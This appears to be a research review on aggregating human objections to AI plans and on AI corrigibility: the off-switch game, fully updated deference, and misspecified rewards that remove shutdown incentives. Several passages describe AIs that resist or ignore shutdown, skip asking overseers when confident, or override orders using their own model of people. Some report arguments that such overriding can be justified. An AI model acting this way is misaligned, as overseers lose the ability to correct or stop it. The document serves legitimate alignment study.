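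The advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts was dangerous. The review *Sudden infant death syndrome prevention* cites studies from Europe and the United States in which babies who slept on their fronts had odds of sudden infant death 2.3 to 13.1 times those of babies who slept on their backs. Deaths fell sharply in the 1990s. *Vital Signs*, a report on infant sleep in the United States, notes that researchers have attributed this fall to safer practices such as back sleeping, although the effect of each recommendation is unclear.

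A panel of ten paediatricians in 1970 would very probably have approved a plan to lay every baby in a hospital on its front, and so would a panel of a thousand, because they had the same training and the same literature. Even when better evidence existed, it spread slowly. *Informal knowledge transfer in the period before formal health education programmes* found 37 articles about sudden infant death in seven English nursing journals between 1985 and 1992, but only four published before 1992 mentioned sleeping position. One correspondent asked other midwives in a 1989 letter whether they should start to recommend a different position, and would have been a lone objector on a panel.

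People can also object together to something harmless. In February 1887 several dozen eminent French artists and writers, including Guy de Maupassant and Charles Gounod, published a protest in the newspaper *Le Temps* against the Eiffel Tower, then under construction, calling it useless and monstrous. They had no obvious reason to lie, but they had similar tastes, and their disapproval reflected how far the tower departed from those tastes rather than any harm to Paris.

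Plans from AI systems may be especially prone to this kind of objection, since an agent can solve a problem in a way that no person would think of. If ten engineers object to such a plan because it looks bizarre, their objections are in effect a single observation. A panel can partly guard against this by asking each judge what would go wrong, and for whom. Different answers to that question are much better evidence against the plan than a shared dislike of how it looks.

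Shared evidence also limits how accurate any panel can be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a revised jury theorem in which the facts that all members rely on are sometimes misleading. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that those facts support the right answer (plus half the chance that they support neither answer). If the agent's descriptions mislead people about one plan in ten and are informative about the rest, even a panel of a million people will misjudge one plan in ten.

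Discussion lets the radiologist tell the other nine judges why old scans matter, but it also makes their verdicts depend on the same sources. A sensible compromise is to record each judge's verdict before and after the discussion, so that the organisation knows how many people noticed the problem on their own.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Sometimes only a few judges know the crucial fact. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method for such cases. Each person answers the question and predicts how other people will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that is more popular than people predicted.

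Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg said no, and expected to be outvoted. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore very high. The actual share was lower, so the method correctly chose "no". Weighting votes by confidence did not help, since both sides were about equally confident.

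The method is closely related to the threshold that Marshall and colleagues recommend. If judges know that roughly 14% of people object to harmful plans and 3% to harmless ones, but do not know which kind they are judging, they will predict an objection rate between the two. An actual rate above the average prediction then indicates harm. The average prediction serves as the threshold, so nobody has to measure hit rates and false alarm rates first. If three of the ten hospital staff objected to the plan when the panel had expected one objection, the method would treat the plan as harmful despite seven approvals.

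Prelec and colleagues tested this method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Across all the questions, it made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most of the predicted votes were close to an even split, so the method had less chance to differ from the majority. For artworks, the method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

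None of these questions was about an AI's plan, and the method depends on conditions that a panel may not meet. The question must have a correct answer, even if nobody can check it. Some judges must have the relevant evidence, so the method would not have helped the paediatricians of 1970. Judges must also be able to predict roughly how others will vote, which is hard for a kind of plan they have never seen. With only ten judges, a difference of one or two objections could be chance. A judge who wants to stop the plan can also cheat by falsely predicting that few people will object, which makes the actual objections look more surprising. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with a scoring system that rewards accurate predictions and honest answers.

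### Harm to a few people

The jury theorem assumes that when judges disagree, some of them are wrong. But sometimes judges disagree because the plan would affect them differently, and each may be right about their own case. Suppose ten people rate how much a plan would harm them from 0 to 10, and nine answer 0 while one answers 10. The average is 1, the same as if all ten expected a trivial nuisance. A headcount gives one objector in ten, which sounds equally reassuring.

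Giving everyone a veto protects that one person, but it becomes unworkable as the group grows. If 50 independent judges each have a veto and each object to 3% of harmless plans, they will block 78% of those plans. A limited veto is more practical. Suppose the hospital stops a plan if the radiologist objects or at least three of the other nine do. If the radiologist objects to 60% of harmful plans and 6% of harmless ones, close to the rates in Yan's experiment, and the others have the rates used above, the hospital will stop 64% of harmful plans and 6% of harmless ones. The radiologist's objections account for nearly all of both figures. But someone has to know in advance whose objection should be enough to stop a plan, and the right person will differ from plan to plan.

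Weighing objections by intensity instead of counting them would let one person who faces a severe harm outweigh several who face a small inconvenience. It would also reward exaggeration, because anyone who wants to block a plan can give its harm the highest rating. It may be impossible to protect people who have a lot at stake without also giving some power to people who pretend they do.

### What training does with disagreement

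When developers use people's verdicts to train a model, they also need a rule for combining them, though they may not realise that they have chosen one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which rule standard RLHF uses. They study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's answers but that the reward model does not see, such as who is answering. They prove that the reward model then ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count:

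Borda score of a response = average share of people who prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that training ranks responses by how often people choose them, assuming unlimited data and a model that can give each response any score. Training raises a response's score while people choose it more often than the model predicts, and lowers the score while they choose it less often. The score stops changing when the response's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the final scores rank the responses by their actual win rates.

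The Borda count reflects where a response stands in each person's ranking and ignores how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is federal aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from seeing this information, and the other 20% gain 10 points because they can now afford college. The average user gains 1.2 points, but four out of five comparisons go against the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Most users have disapproved of something that does good overall, and the developer's data don't show how much leaving it out harms the minority.

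More data would not solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. But ignoring how strongly people feel has advantages, and they caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

With three or more options, the Borda count can differ from a majority vote. Suppose the hospital can delete all old scans, delete only duplicates, or buy more storage. Six of the ten staff rank the options in that order. The other four rank deleting duplicates first, buying storage second and deleting all old scans last.

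| Option | Borda score with a 6–4 split | Borda score with a 7–3 split | 7–3 split, with a second storage option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all old scans | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Delete only duplicates | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Buy more storage | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

In the 6–4 case a majority prefers deleting everything, but the Borda count picks the compromise that nobody ranks last. In the 7–3 case the minority is too small to prevent deleting everything from winning. The last column adds a near-copy of the storage option, buying the same storage from another supplier, which everyone ranks just below the original. Deleting duplicates now wins, although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. They describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many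 close neighbours, but it still requires someone to decide what counts as close.

Real reward models can do worse than the Borda count. A reward model has to score every response with one set of parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can make it rank one response above another even when every person prefers the other. The model fits the comparisons that matter most for its overall accuracy and may misrank a pair on which everyone agrees. The proof does not show that such cases are common, but it means that a trained model can fail to reflect an objection that every judge shares. To rule this out, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) allows each response a correction, called slack, and looks for the smallest slack that lets the scores respect unanimous and majority preferences. A large value means that people care about something that the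 model's features cannot express.

One response to these problems is to collect slightly more information from each person. If each person makes only one comparison, an evenly divided vote could come from people who are indifferent or from two groups with strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to tell these cases apart under fairly mild assumptions, and that the time people take to answer also gives some indication of how strongly they feel.

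Another approach is to make the reward model represent disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each response a range of possible scores, and tested them on data that mixed comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of a set of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. One of the new models did so for 32% of the prompts when responses were ranked by average score, but for 13% when they were ranked by a score near the bottom of the range. With the low score, its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from treating a response as bad if it was bad by some people's standard, which resembles a veto.

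A more radical proposal is to stop using a single score. Majority preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and any ranking then has to overrule one of those majorities. A method called maximal lotteries chooses at random among the responses, with probabilities set so that no alternative would beat the result in more than half of comparisons on average. Under the model of choice that Halpern and colleagues use, this method comes as close as any rule can to guaranteeing high average benefit when only comparisons are available. Choosing at random is reasonable for a chatbot that answers millions of questions, but it would be hard to justify for a decision such as whether to delete a hospital's patient scans.

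### Judges who vote strategically

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the 6–4 case above, the six staff who want to delete all the scans lose to the compromise of deleting duplicates. If they falsely rank the compromise last, its score falls from 0.70 to 0.40, and deleting everything wins with 0.60. Other voting rules have this problem too. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any rule that picks one winner from three or more possible outcomes, without using chance, either lets the same voter decide every outcome or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting.

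A panel that can only stop a plan or let it go ahead avoids the problem. If a plan is stopped when at least three of ten judges object, no judge can gain by voting against their own preference. But judges may still vote on something other than the question the organisation asked. Someone who expects the plan to eliminate their job will object whether or not it would hurt any patients, and if several of their colleagues are in the same position, they will object too.

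## Why an AI unsure of human wishes would heed an objection

A panel's verdict can protect people only if the AI defers to it, meaning that it waits for the verdict and then acts on it. An AI with a fixed goal has a reason not to defer. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so it does better by disabling the switch. The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is a simple mathematical model in which an AI does better by leaving the switch enabled.

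### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a human and an AI. The AI is considering an action that is worth U to the human. Doing nothing is worth 0, and a harmful action has a negative U. The human knows U but can't write down a rule the AI could use to work it out. The AI has only a probability distribution over U, and it aims to get the human as much value as possible. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to approve or reject it.

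| The AI's choice | Value if the human would approve | Value if the human would object |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that the human approves an action worth U. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two choices is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E is the average over the AI's beliefs about U. The first term is what the AI expects from proposing the action, since an approved action yields U and a rejected one yields 0. The second is what it expects from acting at once or switching itself off, whichever is better. The AI should wait if Δ is positive.

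The main result, Theorem 1, concerns a rational human, who approves an action whenever U is at least 0 and otherwise objects. To derive it, let G be the expected gain, which is the probability that the action is good times its average value if it is good. Let L be the expected loss, which is the probability that the action is bad times the average harm if it is bad. Acting at once is worth G − L. Waiting is worth G, because the human lets every good action through and blocks every bad one. Therefore

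Δ = G − max{G − L, 0} = min{G, L}

Neither G nor L can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad, G and L are both positive and waiting is strictly better. This holds even if the AI is 99% sure the action is good, although the advantage may then be tiny. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to a theorem about the value of information, which says that a rational decision-maker never expects to lose by learning something for free before choosing.

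The result depends on the link between the human's verdict and U. Suppose that lightning, instead of a human, can stop the action, and that the action goes ahead with a fixed probability q. Waiting is then worth q × E[U], which can never be greater than both E[U] and 0. Lightning is as likely to stop a good action as a harmful one (a likelihood ratio of 1, in the terms used earlier), so the AI gains nothing by staying exposed to it.

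### Booking a hotel

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell, one of the four researchers behind the game. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely.

Booking at once is worth 10, the midpoint of the range. There is a 60% chance that Alice would want the hotel, with an average value of 30, so the expected gain G is 18. There is a 40% chance that she would not, with an average loss of 20, so the expected loss L is 8. If Rob asks and Alice answers correctly, asking is worth 18, which is 8 more than booking at once because it avoids the entire expected loss. If lightning cancelled 40% of bookings at random, waiting would be worth only 6.

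### When the judge makes mistakes

Now suppose that Alice is fallible. She objects to a share h of the bookings that would be bad for her (the hit rate) and a share f of those that would be good (the false alarm rate), regardless of how much is at stake. Compared with booking at once, asking avoids a loss of h × L and forgoes a gain of f × G. When G is larger than L, acting is the default, and asking pays if

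h × L > f × G

So the likelihood ratio of an objection, h ÷ f, has to be larger than G ÷ L, which for the hotel is 18 ÷ 8, or 2.25.

The same condition follows from a result in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017). They model a fallible human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite preferences, and show that the AI's best choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the human's chance of judging correctly in each case. The AI's beliefs about the action's value can follow any probability distribution, but the five numbers are enough only if the human is as likely to misjudge a large harm as a small one.

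The table applies the rates from earlier experiments and panels to the hotel, where booking at once is worth 10.

| Judge | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge | 100% | 0% | 18.0 |
| One participant in Yan's experiment | 59.6% | 5.9% | 13.7 |
| Ten of Anthropic's testers, if two must object and their errors are independent | 40% | 3.5% | 12.6 |
| The same ten with a correlation of 0.2 | 33% | 7.1% | 11.4 |
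| One of Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 3% | 10.5 |
| The same tester with a higher false alarm rate | 13.6% | 7% | 9.8 |

With one of Anthropic's testers as the judge, asking is barely better than booking at once. Rob should book without asking at the higher false alarm rate, so whether Rob defers depends on a rate that Anthropic did not publish.

A panel whose objections are very reliable can still give the AI almost no reason to wait. If six of ten independent testers must object, the panel almost never objects, so asking it first improves on acting without asking by less than 0.01.

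When L is larger than G, the default is to do nothing, and asking is worthwhile only if the gains from good actions the judge approves exceed the losses from bad actions the judge lets through. Suppose the hotel's value ranges from −60 to 40, so that G is 8 and L is 18. Asking one of Anthropic's testers is then worth −7.8, and Rob should drop the idea without asking. An AI that distrusts its judge may therefore discard useful plans when it is pessimistic about them, but the danger arises only when it is optimistic and skips oversight.

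### Mistakes that depend on the stakes

People may be less likely to make a mistake when it would cost them more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a "noisily rational" human, whose probability of approving an action is

π(U) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β))

β measures how error-prone the human is. As β approaches 0, the human becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows, the verdicts approach coin flips. If β is 10, Alice approves a hotel worth −5 to her about 38% of the time, but one worth −40 only about 2% of the time.

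Across the original range of −40 to 60, this Alice has an average hit rate of 83% and a false alarm rate of 11.5%. Asking her is worth about 16.5. If she had the same average rates but was equally likely to err whatever the stakes, asking would be worth 14.6. The AI therefore has more reason to wait for people who err mostly when little is at stake, and an average hit rate can understate how useful they are.

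However, the model overestimates how well many real judges detect harm. At U = 0 it gives a 50% chance of approval, and the chance of objecting rises as the harm grows, so a noisily rational human objects to at least half of all harmful actions. No value of β can reproduce the low hit rate of Anthropic's testers, because the model doesn't include a general tendency to approve. It describes someone who weighs each proposal with some error better than someone who clicks through prompts.

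If the AI's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting splits into two parts:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′(U) is how steeply the chance of approval rises with the action's value, U, and a correction is a verdict that overrules what the AI would otherwise have done. The second part is what the AI would expect to lose if corrections were random. The first is what it gains because they depend on U, and this gain is larger when the AI is more uncertain. If the AI is fairly sure what to do and the human's approval hardly depends on U, the loss exceeds the gain.

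Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch, since the car's task is clear and a toddler could hardly recognise a real fault. Most people would accept this, but by the same formula the hospital's agent would bypass the staff if it rated their judgement as poorly as the toddler's, even if that rating was unfair.

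### How uncertain the AI should be

Uncertainty gives an AI more reason to wait, but too much of it makes the AI less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an AI that receives a noisy estimate of a customer's preferences before it chooses. The AI produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the estimate justifies. If it is more uncertain than that, it is more willing to wait but ignores good evidence about what the customer wants. The loss is larger when the AI has more actions to choose from, which suggests that deference will sacrifice more value in agents with complicated jobs.

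An AI can also have too little uncertainty because of the way it learns. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a learning stage to the off-switch game. The human first sends the AI comparisons between options, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The AI estimates the human's preferences from these comparisons and then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. If the human sometimes errs, the AI will defer only if it is uncertain about those preferences, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will.

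In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, an AI that kept only its single best estimate of the human's preferences never deferred. AIs that tracked a range of plausible preferences sometimes deferred, and how accurately they calculated the range made relatively little difference. An AI that treated an ordinary reward model's score as the truth and regarded people as fallible would have no reason to ask them.

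Benavoli and colleagues also prove that the human has no incentive to mislead the AI, because the AI is trying to maximise the human's benefit. This result depends on there being only one human in the game. An agent that serves a whole hospital would still have to allow for staff who object to protect their own jobs.

Some apparent errors arise because a question forces people to choose between options they can't rank. For example, a manager who can't rank a cheaper archive against faster access to old scans might, if forced to pick, choose the archive on Monday and faster access on Friday. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, proves that such a person looks irrational to the AI, which weakens its reason to defer. The paper proposes letting people report that two options are incomparable, and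 notes that the comparisons used to train language models usually don't allow this answer.

The earlier signalling-game analysis also covers people who judge options by several competing standards. If such a person is rational, an AI unsure of their wishes has no option that is clearly better than deferring to them. Benavoli and colleagues expect the AI to defer more often in this case, because several standards are harder to learn than one.

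### An AI that is confident in advance

Theorem 1 applies even to a very confident AI, but only because it assumes a perfect judge. In Neth's example, Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking a perfect judge is worth 40.5. If Alice gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob should book without asking. Under the condition above, asking is worthwhile only if the likelihood ratio of her objection is more than 81, and the participants in Yan's experiment reached only 10. For any error rate above zero, Neth can construct a similar case by making Rob more confident.

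Having Rob always listen to Alice's answer doesn't help if he remains free to ignore it. An AI that reasons perfectly never does worse by listening. But if Alice errs 2% of the time, Rob still expects the booking to be worth about 2.8 after she objects, because missing a good hotel through a mistaken objection would lose far more value than a bad booking would. He would therefore listen and book anyway. The game's result is about deference, and an AI can value information from people without deferring to them.

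Neth accepts that an AI should overrule people when they are probably wrong, if it started with reasonable beliefs. But the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. If the people judging its plans are fallible, designers have to get the AI's initial beliefs about those preferences right, which is presumably just as hard. Neth borrows an example from Russell in which an AI considers a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. An AI that was wrongly confident that people wouldn't mind might go ahead without asking.

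Neth also questions whether AIs would always value information. An AI that gives extra weight to worst cases may prefer not to ask, because the answer might mislead it. Even an AI that maximises expected value could sometimes refuse free information if it wasn't certain that it would update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and exact updating is too hard to compute in general. So there is no guarantee that an AI would always value information, though it is unclear how often this would matter in practice. Human error is a more pressing objection, because the measured error rates are far above 1.2%.

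The game also assumes that the AI is already trying to maximise the human's benefit. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such an AI is a difficult open problem. Even an AI with roughly the right aim may fail to defer if its designers made a mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which errors in the reward function remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command.

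Some researchers have therefore looked for deference that doesn't depend on uncertainty. In the follow-up, Benavoli and colleagues propose that an instruction to shut down take strict priority over the AI's other tasks, so that no benefit from a task could outweigh it. They concede that this priority would be hard for an AI to learn from preference data. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of utilities is enough to guarantee deference in an adapted version of the off-switch game.

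### What asking costs

In the original game, the AI faces no penalty for asking. If there is a penalty c, the AI should ask only when Δ is larger than c. Rob would accept a penalty of up to 8 to ask a perfect judge about the original hotel, but only about 0.5 to ask one of Anthropic's testers. Benavoli and colleagues find that an AI that is certain of the human's preferences never asks if there is any penalty, even if the human is perfectly rational. They advise people who want to keep an off switch not to penalise the AI for asking.

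Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a framework in which an AI learns what a person wants by interacting with them. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave examine the burden of giving feedback, along with the assumptions that the human is rational and that the game lasts one round. They imagine a household robot that asks permission before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would rarely do anything unwelcome, but nobody would want it. An AI that takes people's time into account will sometimes act without asking, and this isn't obviously a failure of deference if it still stops when told to.

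People find a long plan with many branches hard to evaluate, so they will make more mistakes when judging it. An AI can instead ask about one small step at a time, which people can judge more accurately, but the number of questions then grows with the length of the task.

A separate problem is that repeating the game can give the AI a reason to ignore a shutdown order. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, and the human responds to the AI's first proposal by telling it to shut down. The AI learns that this action is bad, but another action may be good, and shutting down would forfeit 99 chances to find out. It therefore does better to stay on and propose something else. Freedman and Gleave address this problem by letting the human also answer "wait", which rejects the action without shutting the AI down. If a rational human still chooses shutdown, the AI can infer that it has nothing better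 to offer. For the hospital's agent, this would mean separate answers for "don't delete these scans" and "stop working on storage".

Freedman and Gleave find it somewhat reassuring that when their AIs disobey a shutdown command, they typically pause or seek more information, and are unlikely to carry out the action that prompted the command. But this caution comes from having received an objection, and an AI that decides a question isn't worth asking never receives one.

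Each question may also make later answers less useful. If Anthropic's testers kept a false alarm rate of 3% while their hit rate fell from 17% to 5% over a session, the value of asking about the hotel would fall from 10.8 to 9.9, which is less than the value of booking at once. But the false alarm rate may well fall too, and asking could then remain worthwhile. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when an AI should call on limited human oversight, without assuming that the AI is uncertain about what people want.

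## How an AI can come to discount objections

An AI that now waits for people's verdicts on its plans may later stop waiting, even if those people judge the plans as well as ever. In the off-switch game, the AI waits because it is unsure what people want and can learn about this from their verdict. It has less reason to wait if it already knows most of what it could learn from the verdict, has a wrong model of the people judging the plan, or knows things about the plan that they don't.

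### Confidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when an AI is certain of an action's value, waiting for the human's decision is a best choice only if the human is perfectly rational (Corollary 1). Suppose Rob is certain that the hotel is worth 10 to Alice and knows that she mistakenly rejects 3% of good hotels. Booking at once is worth 10, and asking is worth 9.7. If Alice never erred, both would be worth 10, and Rob would have no reason to prefer either.

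An AI can lose its reason to ask long before it is certain. Suppose Rob starts with the original range of −40 to 60, then studies Alice's past trips and rules out the worst values. If the remaining values run evenly from −a to b, with b larger than a, the expected gain G is b² ÷ 2(a + b) and the expected loss L is a² ÷ 2(a + b). Asking pays if the likelihood ratio of Alice's objection is above G ÷ L, which simplifies to

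likelihood ratio needed = (b ÷ a)²

The table shows what asking adds, compared with booking at once, for three of the judges considered earlier.

| Rob's range for the hotel | Likelihood ratio needed | Perfect judge | One of Yan's participants | One of Anthropic's testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 2.25 | +8.0 | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| −30 to 60 | 4 | +5.0 | +1.8 | +0.1 |
| −20 to 60 | 9 | +2.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
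| −10 to 60 | 36 | +0.7 | −1.1 | −0.7 |

Rob should stop asking one of Anthropic's testers after ruling out anything worse than about −28, and one of Yan's participants after ruling out anything worse than about −19.

An objection that Alice volunteers also has less effect. If her error rates match the testers', her objection lowers Rob's estimate from 10 to about −8 with the original range. With the range of −10 to 60, it lowers the estimate only from 25 to about 15, so Rob books anyway. If Rob's evidence about her is sound, she is better off on average as a result.

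### Fully updated deference

However, Rob's evidence may not be sound. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that uncertainty about people's wishes gives little protection in that case. The argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation.

In its main example, an AI thinks that one of three goals is right and that people know which. It starts pursuing the first, and its programmers reach for the off switch. The AI infers that this goal is wrong and gives each of the other two a 50% chance of being right. Suppose it scores outcomes from 0 to 100 by how well they serve the right goal (the scores are invented). A compromise between the other two goals would score 50. Shutting down is better, with a score of 60, because people would then pursue the right goal themselves, even though they are less capable than the AI.

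But the AI could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself. If it expects to score 90 this way, it should resist shutdown. It doesn't need to finish learning first, because expecting to know better later gives it a reason to resist now. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the human's verdict is the AI's only source of information, but they note that an AI with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

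Arbital explains why it wouldn't work to make the AI believe that it can't discover the right goal by observation. The AI is willing to shut down only because it expects people to act in ways that suit the right goal, and if they do, it can learn the goal by watching them. If no observation could settle the question, the AI would eventually stop looking and pursue the average of the remaining goals, as if it had always been certain of that average.

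The argument applies most directly to shutdown. When the hospital staff reject a single plan, the agent can drop it and go on learning, so it loses little by complying. It starts to discount their objections later, once it thinks it already knows what the staff would want on reflection.

Defenders of uncertainty-based designs reply that the AI in this example resists because it expects to serve people's true goal better than they would themselves. They argue that if it reasons well and the true goal is among the possibilities it considers, it is right and its resistance benefits people. An AI that is wrong about this must have faulty starting assumptions or reasoning, which would damage almost any design. Some add that it is unreasonable to want a rational AI to accept correction forever and never conclude that people are the ones who are confused.

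Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange with Yudkowsky in which Stuart Russell argues that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He adds that even if they had left out the true goal, people would still do well under an AI whose goal gave them 99.9% of the attainable benefit. He also argues that if there were any chance that the AI could do harm just by staying on to observe, it would announce its intention and let people switch it off.

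Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops learning when more evidence isn't worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain. He expects any learning rule people can now state to settle on a goal far from human values. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

The defenders seem right that uncertainty does not cause the trouble. But people want an off switch mainly in case the designers made a mistake they don't know about, and the defence offers little in that case. A more intelligent AI would not necessarily find the mistake, because its designers' learning rule partly determines what it counts as a mistake. With his 99.9% figure, Russell also assumes that the outcome is nearly as good as it could be, but a goal can match human values in almost every respect and still produce a terrible outcome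 because it leaves out one thing.

Yudkowsky's argument also has weaknesses. His expectation that every rule we can now state would fail badly is a judgement, and the argument concerns an AI that has finished learning. An AI that is far from that point, and doesn't plan that far ahead, might defer to humans for long enough to be useful.

It is also unclear how well this describes current AI agents. Neth points out that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. According to Astral Codex Ten, nobody knew in 2022 how to give a system trained by the usual methods this kind of uncertainty about its goal. Russell replied that this was true only of deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program.

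### A wrong model of people

An AI can also discount objections because it misunderstands the people who make them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a person who repeatedly gives orders to a robot and sometimes gives the wrong one. An obedient robot carries out every order. A second robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then does whatever is best by that estimate. Milli and colleagues prove that, if its model is correct, the best robot of this second kind never does worse on average than the obedient one, and that it sometimes disobeys unless the person is perfectly rational.

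This robot combines many orders from one person, much as a panel combines verdicts from many people, so a single mistaken order has little effect after a hundred earlier ones. The more error-prone the person is, the more slowly the robot learns, but the more it eventually gains by using its own estimate. In the long run, it obeys an order only when the order is the best choice anyway, so an objection no longer changes what it does.

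Milli and colleagues then gave simulated robots a wrong list of features, meaning the properties of an action that a person might care about. A robot whose list included irrelevant features still did better than one that always obeyed, and it obeyed more often than it would have with the correct list. A robot whose list lacked some relevant features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than the one that always obeyed.

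They also prove that a robot of this kind never follows an order that no preferences in its model could justify. Suppose the hospital's agent compares storage plans only on money saved and computer speed. Doing nothing scores −1 on both, deleting only duplicates scores 0, and deleting all old scans scores 1. The staff tell the agent to delete only duplicates. No weighting of money and speed makes this better than both alternatives, because anyone who values them should delete everything and anyone who dislikes them should do nothing. The agent therefore treats the order as a mistake. The staff want to keep the old scans to compare with new ones. Because the agent's model leaves out this use, the agent ignores an objection that could have revealed the omission.

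A robot that weighs orders against its prior beliefs may also ignore too many orders if it overestimates how often people err. Milli and colleagues find that a simpler robot, which adopts whichever preferences make the orders so far most likely, avoids this problem. It does so because changing the assumed error rate rescales its estimates without changing which action it ranks best. This robot also obeys the person's first order whenever any other robot that infers preferences would.

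In the simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, by contrast, an AI that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. The results differ because their AI had to decide whether to ask, while this robot has already heard the order.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for the robot to detect missing features. It obeys the first ten orders and calculates what share of them it would have followed if each had been the only order it heard. With a good model, it should have followed nearly all of them. If the share is clearly lower, the robot concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were. A real agent could similarly treat a run of objections it can't explain as evidence against its own model.

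Carey gives an example of how this check can fail. An AI can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It sees the person choose that action every time and concludes that its model is perfect. When it starts to act for itself, it carries out the bad version. If the good version was shutting down, the AI will ignore every later instruction to shut down.

Carey's main example is a sign error. The person's preferences depend on a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and which only the person knows. A safe action is worth 1, while a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a faulty AI instead values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, so either 2 or 54. It is unsure about θ and willing to learn it from the person's orders, but it does not doubt this formula. Because the formula ranks the risky action above the safe one for both values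 of θ, no order can change the AI's choice.

The disaster happens in 5% of cases, when the AI is faulty and θ is 1, and lowers the person's average payoff by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can raise it by at most 1.9, so the person would be better off without the AI. Adding an off switch that the AI is free to ignore does not help, because the faulty AI has no incentive to use it.

The person does better if the programmers hard-code the AI to obey a shutdown order. The person can then order the safe action and then shutdown. A working AI obeys the first order, and the result is 1. A faulty AI starts on the risky action, but the shutdown order stops it, and the result is 0. The average result is 0.9.

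This advantage disappears if the faulty AI can avoid the off switch and still reach its goal. Carey considers rewarding the AI for shutting down, but a large reward would also lead a working AI to shut down. A reward that exactly compensates the AI for what it gives up works only if the AI loses something by avoiding the switch. If it could gain even slightly by avoiding the switch, for instance by putting its hardware to another use, it would avoid it.

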